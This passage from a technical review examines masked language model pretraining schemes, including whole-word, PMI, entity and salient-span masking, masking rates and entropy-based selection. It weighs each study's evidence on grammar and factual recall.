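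By a rough estimate from its overall perplexity, the PMI-masked model may have a perplexity of about 111 on tokens inside collocations. About half of the tokens in the training text belong to collocations on its list. The estimate assumes that the same is true of the test text, and that the model matches the random-span model's perplexity of 4.30 on the other half. A perplexity of 111 means an average probability below 1% for words that a reader could often fill in easily. It is hard to believe that a model that learned so little about collocations would still answer questions better than the others. More plausibly, the single blank itself caused the poor predictions.

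Levine and colleagues take these figures as support for their view that single-token masking overtrains on easy predictions. The perplexities alone can't establish that, because the test is the same task the single-token model was trained on. They did not run BLiMP, but a PMI-masked model would probably do poorly on it under the original PLL, at least on pairs that contain a collocation.

### Test masks in recent work

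Newer comparisons have the same problem. The 2026 Chinese experiment, *Tiny-Scale Chinese BERT Pretraining*, tested grammar with 25 sentence pairs, in which the bad sentence had scrambled or reversed words, lacked a function word, or made no sense. The single-token model preferred the good sentence in 19 pairs and the whole-word model in 17. A difference of two pairs could easily be chance, and each scheme had only one training run. The paper suggests that whole-word masking made the model's internal vectors for different sentences more alike, which may have reduced its sensitivity to word order. That is possible, but the score has its own problems.

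The test counts a sentence as better if its perplexity is lower, but the perplexities in this experiment are suspiciously low. The whole-word model had a perplexity of 1.27 on held-out text, although its final training loss of 4.31 corresponds to a perplexity of about 74 on hidden tokens. This gap is hard to explain unless the model's input included most of the characters it was supposed to predict. If so, perplexity mostly reflects how well the model copies its input, the whole-word model's lower perplexity would be weak evidence of better language modelling, and the grammar scores would be equally doubtful.

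Other recent tests mask words more deliberately. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) masks every token of one content word per sentence, excluding words of more than six tokens, and reconstructs the word from the model's predictions. This makes it easier to compare languages whose words split into different numbers of tokens. But the multilingual models it tests were trained with single-token masking, which rarely hides every token of a long word, so they had little training on this kind of prediction.

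In *Dual-objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained 50 models with different mixtures of left-to-right prediction and blank-filling, and evaluated them on nine tests, including BLiMP. For blank-filling, they used a variant of PLL that also hides tokens after the one being predicted. They tried it with one mask and with six, and kept the better result for each task. In a comparison of masking schemes, this rule would let each model use the number of masks that suits it best, but choosing that number on the test itself would make all the scores slightly too high.

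## Do schemes that hide phrases, names or key words teach more about meaning and facts?

Models trained with masks that target names, dates and other informative words often recall more facts than models trained with random masks. It is less clear that hiding a whole name at once is the reason, because these schemes also give the model more training on names, and few experiments separate the two changes. There is weaker evidence that these schemes improve what models learn about grammar, or about meaning in general.

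### Phrases and names in ERNIE

The shortcut argument also applies to names. A model can restore "Potter" from "Harry" alone, without using the fact that J. K. Rowling wrote the novels. If a model has to restore whole names and phrases, Sun and colleagues expect it to learn how named things are related, what properties they have and what types of event a text describes, without being given a database of facts.

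To find the units, they use a segmentation tool for words and phrases and a name finder for people, places, organisations and products.

ERNIE beat BERT by 0.4 to 1.9 points on the test sets of five Chinese tasks. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because ERNIE's training text included Baidu's encyclopaedia, news and forum posts, and the model had an extra training task built on dialogues. A smaller experiment came closer by adding the masking stages one at a time. It used a tenth of the text and tested on XNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

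| Training text | Masks | XNLI test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Characters | 76.8 |
| 10% | Characters and phrases | 77.3 |
| 10% | Characters, phrases and names | 77.6 |
| 100% | Characters, phrases and names | 78.4 |

Masking phrases and names together raised the XNLI score by 0.8 points, or about 40 more correct answers on the 5,000 test questions. Training on ten times more text raised it by the same amount. In a separate comparison, adding forum dialogues and the dialogue task raised the score by 1.0 points. The effect of masking is therefore no larger than the effect of an ordinary change in training text. XNLI also does not test factual knowledge.

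Sun and colleagues tested knowledge directly on only six passages, removing a name or term from each and asking ERNIE and BERT to restore it. ERNIE got five right and wrongly named Melbourne as the capital of Australia in the other. BERT got none right. When the missing name was the founder of relativity, it produced four characters that don't form a word in Chinese.

That answer suggests that BERT had trouble with the row of blanks as well as with the fact itself. Einstein's name has four characters in Chinese, so BERT had to fill four neighbouring blanks separately. Its training rarely required this, while ERNIE's often did. BERT might have done better with one character visible, although that would also have made the question easier.

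### Phrases from a parser, and labels from a parser

*LIMIT-BERT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a program that analyses each sentence's structure to find phrases to mask. A syntactic phrase is a branch of the sentence's phrase-structure tree, such as "federal paper board". A semantic phrase is a verb or one of the participants in the event it describes, such as who sells or what they sell. For each sentence, the training program chooses at random whether to mask syntactic phrases, semantic phrases or whole words, at BERT's usual masking rate.

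The parser also labels parts of speech, two kinds of syntactic structure and two kinds of "who did what to whom" structure, and the model must learn to predict these labels. A third addition, borrowed from the model ELECTRA, trains the new model to detect words that a generator has swapped in. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues removed one component at a time. They continued training the base version of BERT for 200,000 steps on a tenth of BERT's text.

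| Version | GLUE average | Who did what to whom | Phrase structure | Links between words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 82.6 | 86.3 | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Without phrase masking | 80.2 | 86.2 | 95.4 | 96.6 |
| Without linguistic labels | 82.9 | 85.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 |

Removing phrase masking lowered the GLUE score by 2.4 points and had almost no effect on the three parsing tasks. Removing the labels lowered the parsing scores by 0.2 to 0.7 points and slightly raised the GLUE average. So the labels made the model slightly better at finding phrases, but hiding phrases found by a parser did not noticeably improve this ability.

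The GLUE result is the paper's best evidence for phrase masking, but it comes from one training run per version, and Zhou and colleagues don't specify which masks replaced the phrases. Their main model, with all the components, scored 1.7 points higher on GLUE than a whole-word BERT. Nearly 90% of that lead came from RTE and MRPC, two of the smallest tasks. On CoLA, the grammar task, the model led by 0.4 points.

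In *LERT*, a Chinese experiment, Cui, Che and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of using linguistic information to improve a model. They tagged every word with its part of speech, its grammatical relation and whether it belonged to a name. For one set of models, the mask symbol showed the tag, so a hidden noun had a different symbol from a hidden verb. Another set had ordinary masks and were trained to predict the tag as well as the word. The table gives average scores over ten downstream tasks and five rounds of further training.

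| Linguistic information | Tag shown in the blank | Tag as a training target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.58 | 83.58 |
| Part of speech | 83.14 | 83.72 |
| Names | 83.70 | 83.97 |
| Grammatical relation | 83.43 | 83.72 |
| All three | 83.26 | 84.03 |

Showing the tag usually made the model worse, and asking for it made the model slightly better. A short derivation suggests why. Let x be a hidden one-token word, t its tag and v the visible text. If the word and its context determine the tag, the ordinary penalty splits into two parts:

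−log p(x | v) = −log p(t | v) − log p(x | t, v)

The model's penalty for a blank has two parts, one for working out what kind of word fits and one for choosing the word within that kind. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 that the blank is a noun, and a probability of 0.1 that the noun is "proofs", the correct word. The total penalty is 3.0, of which 0.7 comes from the kind of word and 2.3 from the choice of noun. Marking the blank "noun" removes the first part, so the model gets no practice at inferring the kind of word from context. A model that must predict the tag as well as the word in effect practises that part twice.

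All of Cui and colleagues' models used the same mixture of whole-word masks and masks over several words, so the experiment doesn't test which unit is best to hide. It does show that adding linguistic information to the mask doesn't necessarily help. The gains were small, and the largest came from name tags, which helped most on the task of finding names.

### Filling in facts

Sadeq, Xu and McAuley (2022), in *InforMask*, tested factual knowledge on a much larger scale. Their scheme uses PMI, but for a different purpose from PMI-masking. PMI-masking hides words that predict each other, so that neither gives the other away. InforMask hides a word and tries to keep the words that predict it visible. The value of hiding a word w is

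relevance(w) = Σ PMI(w, u), summed over the visible words u

Here PMI covers words that occur near each other as well as those side by side. In a sentence about a duel between Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort, "Voldemort" has the highest total PMI because it often occurs near "Lord", "Harry" and "Potter". The program would hide "Voldemort" and leave the other names as clues.

For each text, the program draws 30 random sets of words to hide and keeps the set with the highest total relevance. Doing this throughout training would be slow, so Sadeq and colleagues ran it once, counted how often it hid each vocabulary entry, and gave each entry its own masking rate. They then trained with single-token masking at these rates. Names had an average rate of about 25%, compared with 15% for all tokens, and common function words had lower rates.

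The study trained four base-sized models on the same 16 gigabytes of text for three passes. The main test was LAMA, a collection of about 69,000 statements with one word missing, such as a person's place of birth. The score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank among the model's guesses, so a correct answer ranked first earns 1 and one ranked second earns 0.5.

| Scheme | LAMA | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
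|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.549 | 79.08 | 66.48 |
| Random spans | 0.495 | 78.88 | 64.95 |
| PMI-masking | 0.522 | 80.31 | 66.25 |
| InforMask | 0.591 | 80.47 | 67.29 |

InforMask did best on all three tests. Contrary to the Harry Potter argument, the two schemes that hide several words at once did worse on facts than single-token masking. Sadeq and colleagues attribute PMI-masking's result to the words it masks less often. It hides "Airways" more often than random masking does, because the word belongs to units such as "British Airways". To keep the overall rate at 15%, it has to hide single-word names such as "Colorado" and "Nairobi" less often.

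The form of the test may be another cause. LAMA leaves one blank in a complete sentence, the kind of test on which Levine and colleagues' PMI model had a high perplexity. InforMask and single-token masking both train on single blanks, so the fair comparison is between those two, and InforMask leads by 0.042.

Some of that gain may not come from added knowledge. Like a model trained mostly on hidden noun phrases, one trained with unequal masking rates overrates the words that its scheme favours. In a sentence that ends "was born in ■", the true probabilities might be 0.06 for "poverty" and 0.04 for "Paris". Multiplying these by masking rates of 10% and 25% gives 0.006 and 0.010, which puts "Paris" first. If these were the two leading guesses and the answer was Paris, the model's score on this question would double even though it knew nothing more about the person. Many LAMA answers are names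 or other specific words, so this bias raises scores on the test. However, it can't help the model choose between two cities with similar masking rates. A version trained for 40 passes scored 0.732 on places of birth, compared with 0.612 for the large RoBERTa, which suggests that some of the improvement does reflect knowledge.

That longer-trained model also scored lower on grammar, with 52.2 on CoLA against 56.5 for BERT. Sadeq and colleagues suspect that it had too little practice on function words. CoLA scores vary by several points between training runs, so one pair of models can't establish the trade-off, but the explanation is plausible because articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs mark sentence structure much more than they describe the world.

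### Answering questions from memory

Closed-book question answering, in which the model gets a question and no text to search, also tests knowledge of facts. Salient span masking became popular for this task. Guu and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for a system that looks up documents, and *Salient Span Masking for Temporal Understanding* (2023) describes the procedure. A name finder and a search pattern for dates mark names and dates in Wikipedia sentences as salient spans, and the program hides one in each sentence.

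Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, applied this masking scheme to T5, a Google model that writes out the missing text from left to right. Unlike BERT, T5 can therefore use the first word it predicts when it predicts the second. They continued training the largest version, which has 11 billion parameters, for 100,000 steps and then trained it on questions and answers. The score is the percentage of the model's answers that match an accepted answer.

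| Question set | T5 | T5 with salient span masking |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.6 | 34.8 |
| WebQuestions | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| TriviaQA test set | 50.1 | 60.5 |

The 10.4-point gain on TriviaQA is far larger than most differences between masking schemes. The extra Wikipedia sentences alone don't explain it, because Roberts and colleagues found no significant improvement over the original model when they repeated the training on the same sentences with T5's ordinary random spans. But salient span masking hides one name or date, while the ordinary scheme hides 15% of the tokens in random places. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effects of which words are hidden, how many blanks there are and how much text is hidden.

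*On the Influence of Masking Policies in Intermediate Pre-training* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared masks on a wider range of tasks. The researchers continued training BART, a Facebook model that also generates its answers, on Wikipedia for 100,000 steps. The scores are averages over three rounds of further training. ROPES questions are about causes and effects, and WIQA questions are about the steps of a process. Both datasets supply background text.

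| Task | Original BART | Random tokens | One name |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21.8 | 22.9 | 23.6 |
| WebQuestions | 26.2 | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| Natural Questions | 23.7 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| ROPES | 46.6 | 44.6 | 50.5 |
| WIQA | 71.2 | 70.6 | 69.3 |

Masking names beat masking random tokens on all three closed-book tasks, but by less than a point. The much larger gain in Roberts and colleagues' experiment may depend on model size. On TriviaQA, salient span masking beat continued training with BART's original masks by about 2 points with the large version of BART, but by only 0.7 with the base version. On the two tasks with background text, masking names helped with one and hurt with the other, whereas a general improvement in understanding should have helped with both.

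Ye and colleagues also trained a small network to find the parts of a passage most likely to be answers to TriviaQA questions. Hiding those spans raised the TriviaQA score to 24.7, a further 1.1 points above hiding names. The network picked proper nouns even more often than the name-based scheme did, and numbers and adjectives less often. Zhang and Hashimoto similarly found that hiding task-related words worked best. In both experiments, training helped more when the hidden words were closer to those the model would later need.

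Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023), in *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, hid the same share of tokens, 15%, in every scheme and repeated each experiment five times, neither of which the earlier studies had done. They trained a small T5 on 10,000 Wikipedia passages and then on some of the 49,000 questions about those passages. They tested it on the remaining questions, whose answers were all in the passages.

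| Extra training on the passages | Exact answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 0.6 |
| Random tokens or spans | 53.5 | 0.8 |
| Names first | 56.1 | 1.7 |
| PMI-masking | 55.8 | 0.6 |

Hiding names and hiding collocations both beat random masking by more than 2 points, a gap that variation between runs would not easily produce. PMI-masking, which hides collocations, did as well as masking names without needing a name finder, probably because many collocations are names. Its result on LAMA was the opposite. The two studies differ in model and training, but here the model also writes a complete answer after training on questions, rather than filling in one blank. This supports the view that LAMA's format lowered PMI-masking's score there.

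Part of the difference between schemes may lie in what survives further training. A model can learn a fact by filling in blanks and then lose access to it while learning to answer questions. Wallat and colleagues tested this with elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to weights that were important for the earlier task:

loss = question loss + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the blank-filling stage, Fᵢ estimates how much that stage depended on the weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method raised scores by 23% on average, so the models had stored many more facts than the first test showed. Masking names and PMI-masking still scored higher than random masking, but by a smaller margin. A closed-book score therefore depends on both how much the model learned under a masking scheme and how much of that knowledge it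 kept through the next stage.

### Hiding only part of a name

The schemes of Sun and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues hide whole names. *Linguistic Entity Masking to Improve Cross-Lingual Representation of Multilingual Language Models* instead proposes hiding only one token in each name, noun or verb, so that the model keeps more context. It tests this on Sinhala and Tamil, where a word often splits into many tokens. If this hides less than 15% of the tokens, the program hides others at random. The model, XLM-R, trained first on sentences in each language separately and then on pairs of translations.

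The test was again to match sentences with their translations, which depends on meaning more than on facts. Compared with the same two stages of training under random masks, the scheme scored 1.4 points higher for Sinhala and Tamil, 2.4 for English and Tamil, and 1.7 for English and Sinhala. The gains over the original XLM-R were 3.1, 1.2 and 0.4 respectively. The 0.4 gain is doubtful, because the best English–Sinhala model, which hid verbs first, and the original XLM-R both averaged 94.39. The experimenters also chose the best kind of word to hide for each language pair using the same test that produced the final scores, which favours their scheme.

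In a further experiment, the program always hid names first but varied how many tokens of each name it hid, from one to four. The average scores for Sinhala and Tamil were 91.5, 90.4, 83.4 and 83.4 respectively. The difference between one token and two is only about 12 sentence pairs, but the 8-point drop from one to three is about 97 pairs and hard to attribute to chance. Hiding more of a name did harm in this setting, but the model was learning from only about 60,000 sentences per language and may have had too little text to benefit from harder blanks.

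### Different words, or larger units?

A scheme that favours names changes which tokens the model learns to predict, even when the masking rate stays at 15%. Suppose 20 of the 100 tokens in a passage belong to names. Single-token masking hides about 15 tokens, about 3 of them in names. A scheme that masks names first can hide 15 name tokens. The model then gets five times as much training on names and, in that passage, none on verbs, articles or prepositions. A better score on questions about people and places could come entirely from this shift in training.

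The studies differ in whether they can tell the two changes apart.

| Comparison | Words practised | Tokens hidden together |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeq and colleagues: InforMask and single tokens | Different | Same |
| Ye and colleagues: likely answers and names | Different | Similar |
| *Linguistic Entity Masking*: one to four tokens of each name | Similar | Different |
| Cui and colleagues: tags in the blank or as targets | Same | Same |
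| Sun and colleagues: characters, phrases and names | Different | Different |
| Zhou and colleagues: with and without phrase masking | Different | Different |
| Roberts and colleagues and Wallat and colleagues: names and random masks | Different | Different |

The first two comparisons change which words are masked but keep the masked unit roughly the same, and factual scores rise in both. In the comparison that mainly changes the size of the unit, the smallest unit does best, though the masked words also differ somewhat, because masking more tokens of each name leaves fewer masks for the rest of the sentence. The choice of words therefore seems more likely than the size of the unit to explain the gains in factual recall.

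Joshi and colleagues found that favouring names over random spans when masking gave no consistent advantage on tasks where the model had a passage to read. Masking names seems to help mainly when the model has to supply a name from memory.

The size of the hidden unit may matter. In Wallat and colleagues' experiment, PMI-masking, which hides groups of words that predict one another, scored the same as masking with a name finder, even though it had no instruction to prefer names. But Sadeq and colleagues found that PMI-masking hides the words in such groups more often than random masking does, so it also changes which words the model is trained to predict. To show that unit size matters, an experimenter would have to hide the same names equally often under two schemes, whole in one and one token at a time in the other.

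## Is it the unit that matters, or how much is hidden?

Masking a whole name or collocation makes the blank harder to fill, but so does masking more of the text around it. Wettig and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that earlier studies of span masking and PMI-masking had all kept BERT's masking rate of 15%. They asked whether masking larger units would still give better results if single-token masking could use a higher rate. If not, much of the benefit credited to larger units comes from making the prediction task harder.

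When single-token masking hides one token of a four-token word, the chance that it also hides the other three is 0.4³, or 6.4%, at a masking rate of 40%. That is about 19 times the chance at 15%. At the 40% rate, it hides both words of a two-word collocation such as "Kuala Lumpur" in 16% of occurrences, slightly more than the 15% that PMI-masking reaches at the usual rate. For longer units, its share is still well below that of PMI-masking, at 6.4% for three tokens and 2.6% for four. Wettig and colleagues counted how often each scheme completely hid the collocations on the PMI list. Raising the masking rate from 15% to 40% increased the count for single-token masking about eightfold, to roughly the level of PMI-masking at 15%.

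The two schemes still train the model on different blanks. At a 40% masking rate, single-token masking also hides "Lumpur" while leaving "Kuala" visible in 24% of occurrences, which PMI-masking never does. The higher rate leaves the model less context, since it sees only 60% of the text instead of 85%.

### Units and rates in one experiment

Wettig and colleagues trained the large version of BERT, with 354 million parameters, on English Wikipedia and books. They used a recipe suited to limited compute, with 23,000 steps of 4,096 passages, each 128 tokens long. That is about 12 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of the number used in the PMI-masking study's runs of 1 million steps. They compared single-token masking, T5's random spans and PMI-masking at masking rates from 15% to 40%, and averaged the downstream scores over three rounds of further training.

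At a 15% masking rate, masking larger units worked better than masking single tokens, as in the earlier studies. All three schemes improved at higher rates, but spans and PMI-masking peaked at a lower rate than single tokens. When each scheme used its best rate, single-token masking was about as good as the others and sometimes better. On SQuAD, raising the rate could help more than keeping it at 15% and masking larger units.

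Schemes with harder blanks did best at lower masking rates, which is good evidence that unit and rate partly substitute for each other. If larger units helped for reasons unrelated to difficulty, we would expect the best rate to be about the same for every scheme. Model size fits the same pattern. With single-token masking, the best rate was 40% for the large model, 20% for one with 124 million parameters and 15% for one with 51 million, perhaps because a larger network handles hard blanks better. But each setting had only one pre-training run, so the exact ranking of the top settings could be due to chance.

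A high masking rate also loses much of its advantage with longer training, as PMI-masking did. In the short runs, the 40% model led the 15% model by 1.8 points on SQuAD and 0.7 on QNLI. On QNLI, it matched the 15% model's final score in about half the training time. Wettig and colleagues then trained both for 125,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens, with a recipe from RoBERTa. The 40% model's lead on SQuAD shrank to 0.5 points, and on QNLI it trailed by 0.1.

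### Harder blanks or more blanks?

Raising the masking rate hides more context and gives the model more tokens to predict. Wettig and colleagues varied these two quantities separately, calling them the corruption rate and the prediction rate. To predict fewer tokens than they hid, they left some of the masked tokens out of the loss. To predict more, they made several copies of each passage and masked different tokens in each copy. Hiding 5% and predicting 40%, for example, takes eight copies.

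The table shows their results on five GLUE tasks. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. In STS-B, it rates how similar two sentences are, and in SST-2, it judges whether a film review is positive.

| Task | Hide 40%, predict 40% | Hide 40%, predict 20% | Hide 20%, predict 20% | Hide 20%, predict 40% | Hide 10%, predict 40% | Hide 5%, predict 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
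| MNLI | 84.5 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| QNLI | 91.6 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| QQP | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| STS-B | 88.2 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 88.9 | 88.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The model did better when it predicted more tokens and worse when more of its input was hidden. With 40% of tokens predicted, cutting the hidden share from 40% to 5% raised the MNLI score by 2.4 points. With 40% hidden, predicting only half of those tokens lowered the score by 0.8 points. In ordinary training the model predicts every hidden token, so the two shares are equal. A 40% rate then beats a 20% rate because the extra predictions help more than the lost context hurts.

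So difficulty alone is too simple an explanation for what helps. When 5% of tokens are hidden, the partner of a hidden word in a collocation is visible 95% of the time. By the shortcut argument, a model should learn poorly from such blanks, but the model trained this way had the best scores on three of the five tasks. The comparison does favour low corruption, though, because the eight copies take eight times as much computing. It also leaves out SQuAD, and larger units have helped most on question answering.

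The gains from larger units and from higher rates may therefore have different causes. PMI-masking at 15% hides and predicts as many tokens as single-token masking at 15%, so its advantage can't come from making more predictions. Both gains could still have one explanation if the model learns much only from blanks it can't yet fill. PMI-masking would then increase the share of such blanks, and a higher rate would increase their number. The experiment on corruption and prediction did not include larger units, so it can't confirm this.

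### Grammar when most of the text is missing

Wettig and colleagues also trained models at masking rates up to 80%. At 80%, the model had a perplexity of 1,141 on its training task, so it could hardly ever restore the hidden text. It still scored 80.8 on MNLI, compared with 84.2 for the 15% model and 61.5 for a network with no pre-training.

Performance held up less well on CoLA, a grammar test, where the 15% model scored 59.2, the 40% model 61.0 and the 80% model 38.7. On BLiMP, scored with the pseudo-log-likelihood, accuracy on most phenomena was about the same at every rate from 15% to 60%. The 80% model kept 90% of the 15% model's accuracy on average, but this is a larger loss than it sounds because guessing already earns 50%. If the 15% model scored 84, the 80% model would score about 76, which is roughly a quarter less margin over chance.

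Scores on filler-gap dependencies and island effects fell steadily as the masking rate rose. Both concern links between a question word and a distant gap, so it makes sense that they suffer when most of the words in between are missing. In the British National Corpus experiment, whole-word masking instead lowered scores mainly on argument structure and subject-verb agreement. If whole-word masking affected grammar only by making the blanks harder to fill, it should lower scores on similar phenomena to those affected by a high masking rate. The mismatch favours the explanation that the scoring method penalised split words.

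A higher masking rate might also teach a model something about syntax by forcing it to attend to word order. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) tested this with an artificial language in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*. A grammar with known probabilities generated the sentences, so the researchers could calculate the best possible prediction for each hidden word with and without knowing the order of the visible words. The sentences averaged 12.5 words. With one word hidden, the two predictions were nearly the same, but the difference grew as the number of hidden words rose to six.

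They then compared a small BERT with an otherwise identical model that received no information about word positions.

| Hidden words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with positions | 15.1 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| Perplexity without positions | 20.1 | 41.9 | 55.5 | 70.6 | 93.6 | 107.5 |

Lasri and colleagues conclude that hiding more words makes position information more necessary, and suggest it may lead models to capture more of a language's structure. Part of the effect has a simpler cause. A model without positions receives the same input at every blank in a sentence, so it must make the same prediction for all of them. In "The ■ checks the ■", it can't predict "editor" for one blank and "proofs" for the other. This alone can double the perplexity with two blanks and multiply it by six with six. The observed ratio between the perplexities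 of the models without and with positions rises from 1.3 with one blank to 5.3 with six, which is less than the sixfold increase this could cause.

The experiment shows that the task requires word order when several words are missing, but not that a model trained this way knows more grammar. The artificial language also has a fixed word order, and Lasri and colleagues caution against extending the result to natural languages, where order is freer. The BLiMP results for English show no general improvement at higher masking rates.

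### Chosen tokens that stay visible

How much a scheme hides also depends on what it does with the tokens it selects. BERT's scheme leaves 10% of them unchanged, so the model sometimes has to "predict" a word it can see. Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021), in *BabyBERTa*, trained a small model without this step on 5 million words of speech to children. They tested it on minimal pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena, using only words that their tokenizer keeps whole.

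They scored the sentences in two ways. In the first, the model reads the sentence once with nothing hidden, and they add up the penalties for all the tokens. The second, the pseudo-log-likelihood, hides each token in turn.

| Model | Chosen tokens left visible | Complete sentence | Pseudo-log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa, 5 million words | none | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| BabyBERTa, 5 million words | 10% | 60.5 | 77.6 |
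| RoBERTa, 10 million words | 10% | 64.4 | 78.1 |
| RoBERTa, 30 billion words | 10% | 82.5 | 90.2 |

Leaving some chosen tokens visible seems to lower the grammar score by 17 points when the test uses complete sentences, but by only 0.4 points when it uses the pseudo-log-likelihood. The first two rows are averages over ten training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A short calculation suggests why the scores diverge. Suppose the model has to predict a position where it sees an ordinary word x. Under BERT's recipe, the program is equally likely to have kept the original word or to have inserted a random one. An ideal model would then estimate

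P(x is the original word) ≈ p / (p + 1/V)

where p is the probability of x given the rest of the sentence and V is the size of the vocabulary, here 8,192. A word with p = 0.1 gets 0.999, and a word that fits ten times less well, with p = 0.01, gets 0.988. Their log probabilities differ by only 0.01. If the word were hidden, they would differ by 2.3. The score for a complete sentence therefore barely reflects how well its words fit. If the program never keeps the original word, the same reasoning gives exactly p, so it should make no difference whether the tester hides the word. The scores of 77.9 and 78.0 match that prediction.

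Huebner and colleagues also tried raising the share of unchanged tokens gradually from zero to 10% during training. This model did much better than the standard one at first but no better by the end. Their experiment gives reason for caution when comparing any masking schemes. A change that affects 1.5% of all tokens produced a grammar gap five times as large as the one between whole-word and single-token masking, and that larger gap almost disappeared under a different scoring method.

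### Choosing tokens by difficulty

If hard blanks teach more than easy ones, a program could look for them directly and keep the single token as its unit. The adaptive scheme of Edman and Fraser does this by updating a weight for each vocabulary entry:

new weight = 0.2 · old weight + 0.8 · r · (1 − share predicted correctly)

Here r is the overall masking rate, and the program rescales the weights within each passage to keep the average at r. If the model predicts one token correctly 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the program will eventually mask the second about nine times as often.

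The gains were smaller than the paper's averages suggest. At a constant masking rate, the paper reports an average of 70.0 across seven tasks, but the individual scores average 69.0, which is also the value in its appendix, so the gain over 68.5 is about 0.5 points. When the rate falls from 40% to 15%, the task scores imply a gain of about 0.4. The BLiMP score dropped from 70.7 to 70.0 with the constant rate and rose from 70.8 to 71.3 with the falling rate. These results come from training text that includes artificially generated paraphrases. On the competition's original text, the adaptive scheme lowered the downstream average by 0.4 points with one vocabulary size and by 1.0 with another.

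Edman and Fraser also tried a version that measures difficulty by the size of the penalty instead of the share of correct answers. The accuracy version hides more adverbs, verbs, numbers and subordinating conjunctions, while the penalty version hides more proper nouns and word fragments. Yet their BLiMP scores were within 0.3 points of each other at both masking rates, so which of these groups was hidden made little difference to the models' grammar.

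In *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling*, Srinivasagan, Hartung and Georges (2026) choose which tokens to mask by entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about what belongs in a position. They use a trained BERT to calculate the entropy of every token in a passage, then mask 15% of the tokens based on those values. The table gives averages over seven GLUE tasks and two runs for a model the size of BERT-base.

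| Tokens hidden | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Random | 73.3 |
| Highest entropy | 75.0 |
| Lowest entropy | 74.8 |
| Highest in some batches, lowest in others | 76.2 |
| Middle of the range | 57.6 |

In a further version, the model being trained takes over the entropy calculation after an initial phase. On a larger collection of books, this version raised a smaller model's GLUE average from 71.7 to 77.1, which the paper reports as a gain of about 5%.

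The difficulty explanation fits only some of the results. For the smaller model, hiding the most uncertain tokens raised the score by 3.1 points and hiding the least uncertain raised it by 0.4, as expected. For the base model, hiding the least uncertain tokens helped almost as much as hiding the most uncertain. Difficulty also doesn't explain the collapse in the middle of the range. Raising the masking rate to 40% brought no significant improvement, and hiding a single token per passage lowered the score by only about one point.

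The gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. The entropy comes from a model already trained on other text, so the new model benefits indirectly from that training, while the random baseline doesn't. According to the paper's formula, the pretrained model is also given the complete passage, including the token being scored, so the entropy partly measures how confidently it copies a visible word.

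The gains also provide no evidence about grammar. The base models scored between 68.0% and 69.5% on CoLA under every masking scheme, including the one that hid tokens from the middle of the range. The model trained with that scheme scored 35% on MNLI, about what guessing among three answers would give, so a CoLA score of 69% is probably what a model gets by giving the same answer every time.

### What recent encoders do

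Most recent encoders have adopted the higher masking rate without changing the unit they mask. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, introduced ModernBERT, which hides 30% of tokens. They cite Wettig and colleagues to justify the rate, and their account of the training settings mentions no test of the unit. But ModernBERT processed 2 trillion tokens in training, more than 160 times as many as the models in Wettig and colleagues' main experiments on masking rates. In those experiments, the best rate for a model close in size to the smaller ModernBERT was 20%.

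Related work has since adopted the 30% rate. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), which builds on ModernBERT, uses it when retraining a left-to-right model to fill in blanks. Zhao and colleagues start at 30% and finish at 15%, with whole-word masking throughout. *Learning Better Masking for Better Language Model Pre-training* (2022) proposed lowering the rate during training, and also observes that nearly all earlier work on what to hide had looked for coherent units. *MoganBert-TR* does not test whole-word masking, because only 41% of the running words in its Turkish sample split into several tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared units on a newer model, but only at 15%.

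Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, tested masking rates at the scale developers now use. In models with 150 million to 1.3 billion parameters, they found that scores on downstream tasks stop improving after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, even though the loss keeps falling. They then compared masking rates beyond that point, training the models with low rates on more text because they learn more slowly. The table shows the results for the 150-million-parameter model. BEIR is a collection of search tests, and a higher score means that relevant documents rank nearer the top.

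| Test | 6% hidden | 15% hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| BEIR | 43.5 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 45.0 |

Lower masking rates were better for classification and higher rates for search, and the larger models showed the same trends. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier preference for high rates to faster learning in short runs. The evidence from separating corruption from prediction is consistent with this explanation. Once a model has made enough predictions, extra ones help little, but missing context still does damage.

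The GLUE results also count against the shortcut argument. The 6% model was trained on 5 trillion tokens and the 50% model on 1 trillion. If the program hides tokens independently, both words of a pair were hidden about 14 times less often over the 6% model's training, yet it scored two points higher. Training on completely hidden collocations can't be essential for such tasks, at least when text is plentiful.

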